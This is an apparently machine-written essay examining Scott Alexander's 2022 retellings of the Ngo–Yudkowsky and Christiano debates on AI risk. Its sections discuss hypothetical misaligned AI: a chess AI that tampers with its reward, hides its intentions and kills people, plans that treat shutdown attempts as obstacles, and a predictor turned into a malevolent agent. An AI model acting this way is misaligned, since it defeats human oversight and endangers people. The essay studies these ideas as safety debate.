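# Scott Alexander's retellings of the 2021 MIRI conversations on Astral Codex Ten

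## Autumn 2021: the conversations and why they needed a summary

In January and April 2022, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published summaries of two arguments about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be. The arguments took place on a chat server in autumn 2021, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) then published the transcripts almost unedited. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the pessimistic side in both. He and Richard Ngo argued about whether an AI can become very capable without also becoming a planner with goals, and he and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI will change the world gradually or suddenly. The transcripts are as long as a novel, while Alexander's two summaries take about an hour to read, so a newcomer may well read the summaries first, and perhaps only those.

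Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which in 2021 still worked mainly on the technical problem of keeping a very capable AI under control. MIRI has since put policy and communications first, according to its 2024 strategy update. In September 2021, according to MIRI's overview page for the series, Yudkowsky thought the field had made almost no progress and that the situation looked "incredibly grim". Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated the talks with Ngo.

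Both opponents worked on the same problem and took it seriously. Ngo was at OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, by the time the transcripts came out. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation, and in 2018 wrote *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay making the case for gradual change. Other researchers joined later. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy among them.

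Alexander, who writes under a pseudonym, took no part in the chats. He had built a large readership with Slate Star Codex, which ended in 2020 (Crawford, 2021) and was replaced by Astral Codex Ten the next year. In his April retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he recalls following Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the same question.

### The terms of the debate

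Both conversations lean on a handful of terms that the participants mostly took as read.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In the January retelling on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for winning but learns to value boards with more white pieces than black. That program is misaligned even while it wins. When Yudkowsky calls alignment difficult, he means that even a low standard of success is hard to meet. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful system that could do one decisive piece of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

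Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that humans can. Unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess, an AGI could learn bookkeeping one week and drug design the next.

In these transcripts, Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a way of choosing in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action whose results score best. This meaning is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. A navigation program does this in a very limited domain when it compares predicted arrival times and returns the quickest route. Yudkowsky worries about systems that do it across the whole real world.

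A pivotal act is an action that uses an early powerful AI to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip modern AI runs on. He used it to show how drastic such an act would have to be, and said he had in mind a different act that would be easier to align. The idea matters because he expected only a short time, three months to two years in the best case, between the first AGI and the point when too many groups have one.

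Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. In a slow takeoff, AI has large, visible effects for years before that transformation. For example, it might double world economic output over four years while governments watch and respond. In a fast takeoff, the economic figures could look ordinary until one system outmatches everybody within months or even hours. MIRI calls these "soft" and "hard" takeoffs.

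### How the transcripts came about

The first session took place on Discord, a group chat service, on 5 September 2021. Yudkowsky opened by saying that the difficulty of alignment ought to be resolved somehow, "which we can hopefully fully do today", and asked for a break after ninety minutes. The series ran until late November.

Between live chat sessions, the participants also wrote summaries of the argument in shared Google documents and commented on each other's. The published transcript of that first exchange, dated 5 to 12 September, includes these documents along with the messages. The Christiano exchange began on 14 September, after Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for a response to *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky quoted the essay passage by passage and typed his objections under each quotation. Christiano then joined the channel, and the two argued until after midnight. Their argument continued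 in later transcripts, the last of which runs to 27 November.

In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who edited and posted the series, acknowledges Matthew Graves's help with the formatting. The editing was light. The editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. They also moved some replies closer to the remarks they answer, so the messages are not always in the order people typed them.

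Publication began in November 2021. MIRI (2021) posted the *Takeoff Speeds* transcript on the 22nd, while some of the talks were still going on. MIRI reported in its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), dated 1 March, that it had released the final posts the day before. It put the closing transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), on its own blog on 2 March, and five of the participants answered readers' questions the same day. In the invitation, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), the organisers said they were holding the session partly to help people digest the series.

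### Why readers struggled

The length of the conversations was the obvious obstacle to reading them. In the question session, hosted on LessWrong as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a reader cited the forum's count of 198,846 words for the series, compared it to "a decent-sized novel", and asked whether anyone planned to invest in summaries. The series would take around fourteen hours to read at an ordinary speed. Alexander, a fast and practised reader of long documents, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had been trying to "trudge through them".

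The conversations were hard for a newcomer to follow. An older copy of the overview page lists the reading MIRI regarded as background: *Rationality: A–Z*, Yudkowsky's enormous collection of essays on reasoning; his book *Inadequate Equilibria*; Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; and several shorter pieces. Some participants had been arguing with one another for years and alluded to old disputes in half a sentence. The topics also change often. A reader's notes on the Issawiki page *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* describe the second Ngo transcript as one that "jumps between a lot of different topics", some about AI and some about how to reason about AI.

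Ngo and Yudkowsky talked past each other in the first transcript. Ngo tended to ask questions, and Yudkowsky tended to respond to the misunderstanding he suspected lay behind them. When Ngo asked whether a certain possibility was a crux, meaning a point that would change Yudkowsky's mind about the larger question, Yudkowsky replied with a sentence of nearly ninety words about searching for states that score well, then a paragraph on an earlier debate with someone else. Ngo's next question is timestamped a minute before Yudkowsky finished that answer. Later Ngo proposed that they look at what doing science and taking over the world have in common, which was close to the central issue, and Yudkowsky began by saying he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

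One reader lost patience in the comments, writing that Yudkowsky "could have agreed or disagreed or corrected" but kept choosing none of these, and that he should "take lessons in communication from your younger self, Scott Alexander, etc." The reader admitted to not reading to the end, and another commenter replied that a bare yes would have misled, since Ngo's word "agentic" had no agreed meaning. Still, Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in a note he wrote in November for the top of the transcript. He said that he had arrived with prepared guesses about where Ngo might be stuck, that Ngo had arrived with questions, and that his own replies looked evasive on rereading.

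In the same note he asked anyone summarising the dialogue to write that he replied such-and-such, rather than that his main idea is such-and-such. He explained that he argues differently with each person, depending on what that person finds hard to accept, so a transcript shows which objections came up but little about how he ranks his own reasons. Earlier summaries had already gone wrong on this point. The rule is awkward for a blogger, because a short account is largely meant to rank the points.

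In his reply to the reader who had counted the words, Bensinger mentioned having written MIRI's overview page and said he preferred partial summaries that go deep to complete ones that stay shallow. He also preferred summaries built around the writer's own view to anything "maximally objective and impersonal". By then Alexander had already published a summary of the kind Bensinger preferred, and Shah had summarised the Ngo dialogue for specialists in the Alignment Newsletter (2022).

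### The form Alexander chose

Alexander published the January retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents*, as a "Practically-A-Book Review". He uses the label when he reviews a long text as if it were a book, explaining its argument, quoting it at length, and arguing with it. His readers recognise the category, and the blogger titotal left these reviews out of the count as a separate type in *The walled marketplace of ideas*, a statistical critique of Alexander's book reviews. Alexander continued the series with a second post in February 2022, on Yudkowsky's attack on a method of forecasting AGI from biology, and a retelling of the Christiano debate in April.

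A review in this style mixes four kinds of text, and it takes some care to tell them apart.

Alexander copies whole blocks of the transcripts, including Yudkowsky's statement of why a pivotal act is necessary, but some of his quotations come from elsewhere. The January retelling ends with Yudkowsky's answer to a question from Alexander himself. In the April retelling, many of Christiano's lines come from the 2018 essay, so "Paul answers" can introduce words written more than three years before the conversation. The wording of these quotations can be exact, but Alexander chose where they appear in the argument. He did warn readers that the real story was scattered over several posts and chat logs, and that he would summarise it "as if it all happened at once".

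When Alexander paraphrases, he states a participant's view in his own words, often marking it with a phrase such as "His thinking is something like". These are the passages to check against the transcripts. Some restate a message, while others infer a state of mind. For example, Alexander introduces the April discussion of self-improving AI as "where I think Eliezer most wants to take the discussion", which is almost the kind of sentence Yudkowsky had asked people not to write.

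The illustrations are cases that Alexander made up to explain a point. In January he imagines an infinitely good version of GPT-3, and in April he imagines a company that forgot to set up a sales department, and Elon Musk with a computer for a brain. These can be judged by how well they fit the argument, but not by their accuracy as reports. Illustrations that carry a participant's name need more care. Alexander presents the infinite GPT-3 as a proposal "I imagine Richard saying", and in April he introduces a reply for Christiano with "I think he'd say". He makes clear each time that he is imagining their views, but a hurried reader could easily think that Ngo or Christiano had made these arguments.

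The verdicts come last, where Alexander says who persuaded him. In January he reports that Yudkowsky talked him out of an argument for narrow, tool-like AI that he had once accepted, and in April that Christiano convinced him not to rely much on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. These verdicts are evidence of how one intelligent outsider reacted. They can also affect the paraphrase around them, since a writer who finds an argument weak may give it less space.

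### How much he compressed

The January retelling is about 28,000 characters long, including quotations. The transcript it covers has roughly 175,000, including the documents printed in it, so Alexander reduced it to about 16% of its length. By a rough count, quotations make up a little over a quarter of the retelling, which leaves some 20,000 characters of Alexander's own prose, or 11% of the transcript's length. Even the 16% figure overstates how much of the debate he covered, because Ngo and Yudkowsky went on to fill three more transcripts. MIRI (2022) told its newsletter readers that Alexander had reviewed "the first part" of the debate.

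The same kind of ratio would be misleading for April, because Alexander drew that retelling from several transcripts, the 2018 essay, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and many blog comments. It has about 46,000 characters, again a little over a quarter of them quotation. Both retellings can be compared with the whole series, which LessWrong counted at 198,846 words. At six characters per word, including spaces, the January retelling is about 4,700 words, or 2.4% of the series, and the April one is about 7,700, or 3.9%. The April figure overstates how much Alexander compressed Christiano's side, since Christiano is absent from much of the series, and it doesn't account for the other sources Alexander condensed.

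## January 2022: the Ngo dialogue retold as a dispute about tools and agents

In its index of the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, MIRI describes the first Ngo dialogue as a discussion of pivotal acts. Shah condensed Yudkowsky's side into a numbered argument in the Alignment Newsletter. Alexander organised his retelling around tool AI, which does one bounded kind of task, such as playing chess, and agent AI, which plans and acts towards goals. He tells readers that these terms are his own, and that Yudkowsky and Ngo had said "epistemic" or "pattern-matching" where he writes "tool", and "consequentialist" where he writes "agent".

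Alexander's retelling makes the dialogue much easier to follow, and most of it matches the transcript. He tends to go wrong by looking for a dangerous agent hidden inside the machine, whereas Yudkowsky kept saying that the danger lies in the work people want the machine to do.

### The shared assumptions and the reward counter

Alexander opens with three beliefs that he says both men accept, "if only for the sake of argument". They are that superintelligent AI is coming, possibly soon and suddenly, that it could destroy the world if it wanted to, and that it is likely to malfunction catastrophically unless its makers specifically prevent this.

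Ngo and Yudkowsky never drew up such a list. Near the start, Ngo granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult, and added that by then AIs would be doing most of the work. Minutes later he wrote that he was "fairly uncertain over a broad range of possibilities" about how hard the problem would be. Three hours in, he remarked that reasoning from pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", then agreed to continue with it. So the qualifier "for the sake of argument" matters a great deal in Ngo's case, particularly for the third belief.

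To explain that belief, Alexander tells a story about a chess AI. Its programmers train it with a number in the computer's memory that goes up whenever it wins. A weak AI can only raise the number by playing well. A powerful one could break into its own memory and set the number as high as it liked. It would have reason to kill everyone first, because people might stop it and because they are using atoms that it could turn into chips for storing larger numbers. Until it is strong enough to do this, its best strategy is to play good chess and hide its intentions. Alexander adds that, as far as he knows, neither man is committed to this particular story.

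Neither man tells the counter story in the transcript. The closest passage is about obedience. Ngo suggested that if developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of training data, it might become roughly as strong in the AI as the survival instinct is in people. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes. Humans have no such instinct, although natural selection rewarded little else. Yudkowsky said that optimising hard for something gets you "contextual correlates to it". Alexander's alternatives to the counter story include this idea and are much nearer to the transcript. In one, an AI comes to love white chess pieces, and he compares it with humans, who learned to "have lots of sex" when evolution was selecting for having lots of children.

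The counter story also drew objections. In one exchange, Alexander's readers discussed whether programmers could simply reward the AI for raising the number *by winning at chess*, so that tampering wouldn't count. The reply was that this is much harder to specify than "make this number go up" and would fail in its own ways.

A better objection is that in much of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), the AI never needs information about the reward number. The training program uses the number to adjust the AI's internal settings, and the AI ends up with behaviour that tended to score well. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* contrasts such systems with programs in the style of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which search through future moves and maximise reward directly.

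Strong chess programs also search, but only through legal chess moves, none of which changes the computer's memory. The distinction therefore does not rescue Alexander's example. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Go in a later chat with Alexander, which MIRI published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. He called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist" and said it would not try to improve itself, because its goal-seeking covers only the game.

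In the same chat he described when ordinary training might be good enough even for a human-level AGI. The training environment has to match the environment where the AI will work, nothing the AI outputs during training can hurt its operators, the reward has to capture everything they want, and the AI must not exceed human-level general intelligence. An ordinary chess program meets these conditions about as well as anything does. Most of the danger in Alexander's story comes from assuming a player that also understands computers, people and atoms, which would be an AGI that somebody happened to train on chess.

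### The pivotal act and the melted GPUs

Alexander quotes Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act almost in full, including his argument that it requires an AI because humans seem unable to carry out such an act on their own.

Alexander leaves out the next sentence, where Yudkowsky asked for the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that is still powerful enough. But he paraphrases the idea when he says that a narrow AI, one that cannot consider the whole real world, might be easier to align than one that can do anything. The transcript supports this paraphrase, since Yudkowsky expected that about 98% of any workable solution would be keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and 2% would be getting it to think safely about the one it did.

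Alexander represents the example of melting all GPUs less accurately. His quotation ends with the warning that this is "not the most alignable act". In the transcript, Yudkowsky then explained that the nanomachines would have to operate in the open world among countless complications. He used the example in place of the easier act he had in mind, partly so that he could tell anyone shocked by it that he had no plan to do it. Alexander treats it as a working proposal in which a tool AI designs the nanomachine, the GPUs melt, and researchers solve the rest of alignment at leisure.

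Melting the world's GPUs stands in for an easier act that Yudkowsky had in mind and declined to name. The substitution hardly affects most of the argument, which works with any act of similar power, but it does affect the conclusion. Even if Yudkowsky is right that no tool AI could safely design machines to melt the GPUs, one might still be able to do the easier act safely.

### Tools, agents and memorised patterns

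Alexander calls Ngo's position "in some ways a recapitulation" of an argument by Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, though nobody mentions Drexler in the transcript. According to this argument, someone who wants to cure cancer should build a program that cures cancer the way a chess program plays chess, and leave out the part that makes plans of its own.

Alexander's standard example of a tool is a chess program, which is narrow, since getting better at chess won't teach it to drive, and has no wider goals. He treats these two properties as one. Ngo wanted to know whether an AI that wasn't narrow could understand the world much better than humans do while being much less "agentic", by which he meant having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. He also thought agency came in degrees, which is easy to miss when the only choices are "tool"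 and "agent".

Yudkowsky's scale doesn't match the labels either. In the later chat, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why GPT-2, an early language model, counted as less consequentialist than a human. Alexander thought it had a goal, to imitate text, and pursued it very consistently. Yudkowsky answered that a blender is very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending apples. He would start to suspect it had that goal if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and found its way to the apples, and did so in several different houses.

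By that test, programs of AlphaGo's type are *more* consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because search is so much of what they do, but they are consequentialist only within a very narrow domain. GPT-2 has some knowledge of nearly everything but, as far as Yudkowsky could tell, doesn't steer towards any outcome. He fears strong search combined with wide knowledge. Alexander's distinction between tools and agents puts AlphaGo and GPT-2 in the same category, though AlphaGo lacks the wide knowledge and GPT-2 lacks the strong search.

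Alexander blurs a quotation in the same way. He writes that Yudkowsky considers modern tool AIs to be just "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". Yudkowsky wrote those words only about GPT-3, which he called a complicated story and contrasted with MuZero, a DeepMind game player that gets stronger when it is allowed to search further ahead. Soares made the wider claim a few days later in the conversation, when he named shallowness as one reason why neither GPT nor AlphaZero had destroyed the world.

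Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that shallowness won't last because hard problems contain many subproblems. A training process could find a separate trick for each one, but it will often be easier to find a few general patterns that solve them all, and general patterns also work on problems outside the training. In his example, a system trained only on red cars that learns to drive them very well will have nearly everything it needs to drive a blue one. Similarly, our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other but turned out to be able to prove theorems.

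Alexander keeps the example of handaxes but leaves out the one about cars. He says humans got from handaxes to theorems because they have "a consequentialist drive to seek coherence and useful patterns in data". The word "drive" is unfortunate, because in the same transcript Yudkowsky worries that people will picture the danger as a matter of "goals and drives being absent or present". He means that certain ways of solving problems generalise whether or not anything in the system wants them to.

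The car analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because driving a red car and driving a blue one are the same skill. Designing a molecule and manipulating a person have much less in common, and Ngo was asking how much. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by piling up shallow patterns. He also called a nanotechnology designer that never learns to think about humans one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles", though he didn't expect it to happen.

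### The hypothetical planner

In the second session, on 8 September, Ngo asked about an AI that writes plans and leaves humans to carry them out. Yudkowsky didn't think this alone made the AI safer. If a superintelligence is designing nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. He presumed Ngo didn't think the safety came from having a person do this, and Ngo didn't say otherwise.

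Alexander turns this exchange into the first of two "safety features", an AI "stuck in a box". He answers it at greater length than Yudkowsky did and points to his older writing on the subject. He also makes the good practical point that any plan worth asking for would be beyond human understanding, so the people checking the nanomachine design would have to approve it without understanding it. His guess that Ngo wasn't relying much on the box is fair.

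After a break, Ngo offered a better idea, a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. Given a hypothetical situation, the system still produces a plan, which would work if the situation were real. In his written summary, Ngo said that such a system is "doing consequentialist reasoning without itself being a consequentialist". By his definition, a consequentialist would also have to choose its own outputs as a means to its goals.

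Alexander describes this as an AI that "doesn't realize the universe exists, or something to that effect". You can ask it how to defeat Voldemort in the Harry Potter universe or how to end world hunger in ours, and it treats the two questions much the same way. The examples are vivid, but the second changes Ngo's scenario, in which the planner was working on a situation "that we're not actually in". Yudkowsky's argument against Ngo used this same change, giving the planner our own world to work on.

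Someone had to take that step, because a planner that is only asked about Voldemort can't help with a pivotal act. Its imaginary situation has to resemble the real one closely enough for the plan to carry over, and then it is in effect planning for the real world. Alexander was assessing a rescue plan, whereas Ngo had said he was trying to pin down a concept.

### "The structure of planning"

Yudkowsky conceded more than the retelling suggests. He said that Ngo's planner was a coherent thing to describe and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Alexander summarizes this as "slightly better than nothing". Ngo had similarly understated the concession as "slightly safer", in a document where Yudkowsky corrected other phrases but not this one. Alexander prints the whole reply just below his summary, so readers can see the original wording.

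One objection in the reply is that training a system on imaginary problems might not make it care only about imaginary problems, just as evolution failed to produce animals that care only about their genes. Even if it did, a plan that would kill or "brain-corrupt" its operators in an imaginary situation might do the same to the people reading it in the real one. The reply also includes a thought experiment in which the safe-seeming planner is given a real problem, with nothing inside it changed. The planner is now dangerous, so the danger can't have come from its caring about reality. The conclusion, "It was the structure of planning!", is the best-known phrase from this part of the dialogue.

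Soares explained this more clearly in notes he wrote four days later, which Alexander doesn't use. He imagined a plan for getting rich that works almost every time anyone follows it. Such a plan must include ways of noticing obstacles, such as competitors, and getting past them, which makes it frightening no matter who or what wrote it. He compared it to a laser that refocuses itself in fog. Humans who try to switch the system off or change its aim are, like the fog, obstacles for the plan to overcome.

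Some mathematics underlies the comparison. Suppose a plan is to trade five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges. Anyone who follows it loses one orange each round. A plan that avoids this kind of waste will look as if a single consistent set of preferences had produced it. The theorems on this subject don't identify those preferences, so you can tell that a successful plan is aimed at something, but not what. Soares thought this gap was much of the problem.

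This is a good argument that powerful plans are dangerous if they are badly aimed, but it gives no reason to expect them to be. For that, Yudkowsky relies on a separate claim, that training produces correlates of what you reward. His case needs both, but Alexander puts the claim about training in his opening assumptions, far from this argument. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue written for the forum LessWrong, makes the link clearer. One of its speakers says that the problem lies in the "actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people mistakenly locate it in an AI that decides things.

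Ngo answered that a plan might have a part that helps whoever carries it out and a part that works against them, and that training might shrink the second part. Yudkowsky mocked this as a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part. Ngo agreed that the parts could not be separated, but said one could still be much larger than the other. Alexander stops quoting the exchange there.

### One line of shell command

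Soares, as moderator, then guessed that readers would be thinking that the planner only describes plans, while the frightening AI carries them out. The reply a minute later was that this is a difference, but that only "one line of outer shell command" separates the planner from the "Big Scary Thing".

Alexander correctly credits this remark to Yudkowsky. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript, Soares writes at 13:29 and Yudkowsky at 13:30. Some copies of the retelling have lost the speakers' names, so the remark appears to be part of Soares's message. Those copies also leave it unclear who said "I think we're getting closer to the same page now" (Ngo) and who made the joke about the potion.

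A shell command is an instruction that someone types to a computer's operating system, outside the program itself. The people involved disagreed about what this one would do. As a reply to Soares, it should send the plan to something that can act on it. In his summary, Ngo took it to give the planner our own situation as input. Alexander's version, "connect model to output device", is closer to the first reading. On any of these readings, the point is that a tiny change from outside would be enough, because the planner already has the ability.

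One reader of the transcript found this shallow. The reader wrote that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, but that we understand guns through a causal account of which operations are deadly. The complaint is fair. Yudkowsky's remark is a sound reason for caution, since people do treat loaded guns with care, but as a forecast it also needs some account of who or what would add the line.

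### GPT-∞

To make the remark intuitive, Alexander invents GPT-∞, a version of GPT-3 that predicts perfectly how a piece of text continues. He imagines Ngo giving it the heading for a paper that completely solves AI alignment. The argument is that a perfect predictor would write the real paper, and that a text predictor surely has no malevolent agent inside it.

Alexander replies with another prompt, which introduces a list of the actions a malevolent superintelligence took in our present situation. By the same assumption, GPT-∞ gets every action right, so it contains a perfect model of such an agent. Somebody would only have to connect that model to its output to turn GPT-∞ into the agent.

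Part of this argument works. Given any history of events, a perfect predictor would name the action the imagined agent would take next. A short program could carry out that action, add the result to the history and request the next prediction. From the outside, no one could tell this arrangement from the agent. So an accurate enough model does contain the agent's ability, and the part it lacks can be very small.

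The problem is with "infinitely good", because a predictor is good if it predicts the text that would come next. Most documents that claim to have completely solved a famous problem are wrong, and every existing account of a superintelligence's actions is fiction. The most accurate continuations would therefore be a confident, mistaken paper and a science fiction story. To get a correct solution or a true account, you have to assume that GPT-∞ treats the heading as true. Alexander calls the assumptions silly and applies them evenly to both prompts, but you can learn little from the result about what a better GPT-3 would do.

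Containing a model of something is also different from being disposed to act like it. If GPT-∞ can model a malevolent agent perfectly, it can model a kind one just as well, so something has to select the malevolent one and run it. In *How would a language model become goal seeking*, a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum got stuck on this problem. They could see how a language model might be a dangerous adviser to a person or a company, but not how it would go from producing text to acting without some outer loop.

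Alexander sees the gap and answers that training might "accidentally complete the circuit" if acting as the malevolent agent would earn more reward. It is hard to see how this could happen in a system trained only to predict existing text, because each word is scored on whether it matches what somebody has already written, and scheming doesn't improve the match. The worry makes more sense when a system takes actions during training and is scored on the results, since cheating can then raise the score. Alexander admits that he couldn't say whether the chance of such an accident is 50% or 99%, and he put that question to Yudkowsky.

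GPT-∞ is also an odd example to use for Yudkowsky's views, because he suspected that scaled-up versions of GPT would *not* approach superintelligence before some other kind of system ended the world. He had also already rejected the idea of saving the world by predicting text, in a parenthesis on the first day that Alexander doesn't mention. He said that you would be trying to get fully general abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, and that this "doesn't actually help". To write a paper that really solves alignment, a system has to do the thinking that solves it, and that thinking is the dangerous work. This objection applies to the first prompt as it stands, without assuming that anyone has bad intentions. Alexander's second prompt makes the danger easier to picture, but it puts the danger back in a hidden character with bad intentions, where Yudkowsky had just told readers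 not to look for it.

### The cat, the mouse and willpower

Alexander discusses the cat last and says it interested him "for reasons totally unrelated to AI". In the transcript, the discussion of the cat leads up to that of the planner.

Ngo began with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. It does impressive things that he would call pattern recognition rather than a search for good results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then tried to find the part of a cat that does the goal-seeking between seeing a mouse and moving its paws.

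Yudkowsky resisted the idea that agency has a location in the brain. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain. The next time, the cat may just look up the adjusted patterns, with no search happening anywhere, and past failures have shaped all of those patterns towards catching the mouse. If the visual cortex does not change after a failed hunt, then to that extent it isn't part of this loop of failure and adjustment.

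Half an hour later Ngo applied this to AI, asking why a planning system couldn't output plans without pursuing goals if the visual cortex can recognise objects that way. That question leads directly to the hypothetical planner. Because Alexander moves the cat to the end, his readers meet the planner without the reasoning that led to it.

The next exchange caught Alexander's attention. Ngo said that animals seem to have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't call them "levels". He said evolution built the other two as local rules, one that learns from success and failure and one that searches through imagined plans.

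Alexander writes that he may have jumped in his chair. He had long wondered how a brain decides between an impulse and a considered plan, as when a heroin addict chooses between buying more heroin and buying food for his child. He says Yudkowsky's "(implied)" answer is that the brain treats both as plans and gives more weight to whichever has brought more reward in the past, much as it would choose between McDonald's and Pizza Hut.

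This may be a good theory of willpower, but Yudkowsky didn't state it. He objected to a word, and said nothing about how the two rules compete or whether the brain compares them on a common scale. Alexander was honest to label the theory "(implied)", since it is his own idea.

In February 2022, Alexander developed another idea from the passage in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if pleasure and pain trained your visual cortex, it would learn not to see lions, which would get you killed. Alexander concludes that rewards train the parts of the brain that choose actions, and mostly leave alone the parts that work out what is true. Some tasks fall in between. Checking whether you owe tax is an action, but its purpose is to find something out, and people who dread the answer put it off. He suggests that if political thinking runs partly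 on brain circuits that rewards can train, people will drift towards comfortable beliefs.

Several readers disputed the picture of learning behind this, and Alexander printed their replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A commenter called Fox pointed out that in reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on the situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so a system that learned from rewards could learn to see lions. Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, said that the brain learns a map of what is good and bad and then moves towards the better parts of it. Unpleasant facts belong on the map, which is why people remember terrible events so well. Others said that being eaten is worse than being frightened, so looking brings more total reward.

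Alexander answered with the example of someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow pleases this person, a red one hurts, and misreading an arrow never causes any further harm. Yet they never start to see red arrows as green. The example is a good answer to the claim that the risk of being eaten keeps vision accurate, but Alexander admits that it does not rule out another explanation. Rewards might shape vision only in broad ways, so that any change that made red arrows look green would also ruin the person's sight for everything else.

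In their later chat, Yudkowsky told Alexander that he agreed with the motivated reasoning post. That is decent evidence that Alexander understood this part of the cat passage. The chat isn't evidence that he understood the theory of willpower, since neither of them brought it up.

### Tools and agents by late 2026

Alexander wrote in January 2022 that tools had "had a good few decades". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated that a program able to beat the best humans at chess might prefer to give up chess and study philosophy. Programs later beat the best humans and continued to play chess. As Alexander saw it, Ngo hoped that tools could keep succeeding in this way, and Yudkowsky was fairly sure that they couldn't.

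The question dated back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents and said that a tool should be the default picture of AGI. The writer Gwern later disagreed, arguing that tools that only advise people would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act for themselves. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, revisited the disagreement. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing chatbots but thought Gwern was winning, because companies were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

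By late 2026 Gwern has won that argument against anyone who expected the most capable general systems to remain advisers. The leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Yudkowsky's shell command has also proved to be a good description of the engineering. At its simplest, the software that turns a language model into an agent is a loop that reads the model's text, runs any commands it finds there and gives the results back to the model. People add this loop because they want the work done, so a safety argument that depended on nobody connecting the model's output to anything would have failed within a couple of years.

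Alexander's own conclusion was different, and the spread of agents supports it much less. He feared that developers trying to build a tool would end up with an agent by accident, because training tends to produce agents. Developers instead built agents deliberately, so nobody knows what a text predictor would have become if its makers had kept improving it without connecting it to anything. Narrow tools haven't turned into agents either; chess programs, for example, are stronger than they were in 2022 but still only play chess.

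The record is mixed for Ngo as well. In 2021 he took comfort from GPT-3's ability to do some reasoning without first learning to act in complex environments, and said he would be much less optimistic if that order were reversed. Language models went on to learn a great deal from text alone, and developers then used large amounts of reinforcement learning to make them better at reasoning and at long tasks. Understanding arrived before agency, as he expected, but the gap was short and companies were in a hurry to close it.

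None of this shows whether an agent able to carry out a pivotal act would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes. A commenter in the 2023 discussion recalled a talk in which Soares explained how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room, and observed that ChatGPT handles most requests with common sense. Another replied that this wouldn't matter if somebody trained a system that planned brilliantly and single-mindedly pursued one simple goal. ChatGPT's responses to short requests are weak evidence about agents that work unsupervised for hours, and nobody had built the kind of system the second commenter described.

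## What the January retelling left out of Ngo's case

The January retelling includes little of Ngo's own case. Alexander said he was reviewing one transcript, which records what Ngo and Yudkowsky wrote between 5 and 12 September 2021. That transcript contains Ngo's argument about degrees of agency, his choice of pivotal act, a discussion of obedience and a brief exchange about governments, all of which Alexander cut. Ngo made other parts of his case elsewhere, in a second conversation, a document he wrote on 25 September and a later talk.

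### Agency by degrees

In his summary of the first session, Ngo wrote that AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at jobs such as alignment research that need less agency, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. People could then use those AIs to work on alignment before the dangerous kind arrived.

Ngo was forecasting what training would produce on the way to more dangerous systems, whereas the tool AI position that Alexander traces to Drexler is advice about what to build. The AI Ngo imagined need not be narrow, since it could understand mathematics, and perhaps several sciences, better than people do, and it might have some agency. He was even willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have real-world goals, provided there was "a lot of space" between human intelligence and the level at which such goals appear.

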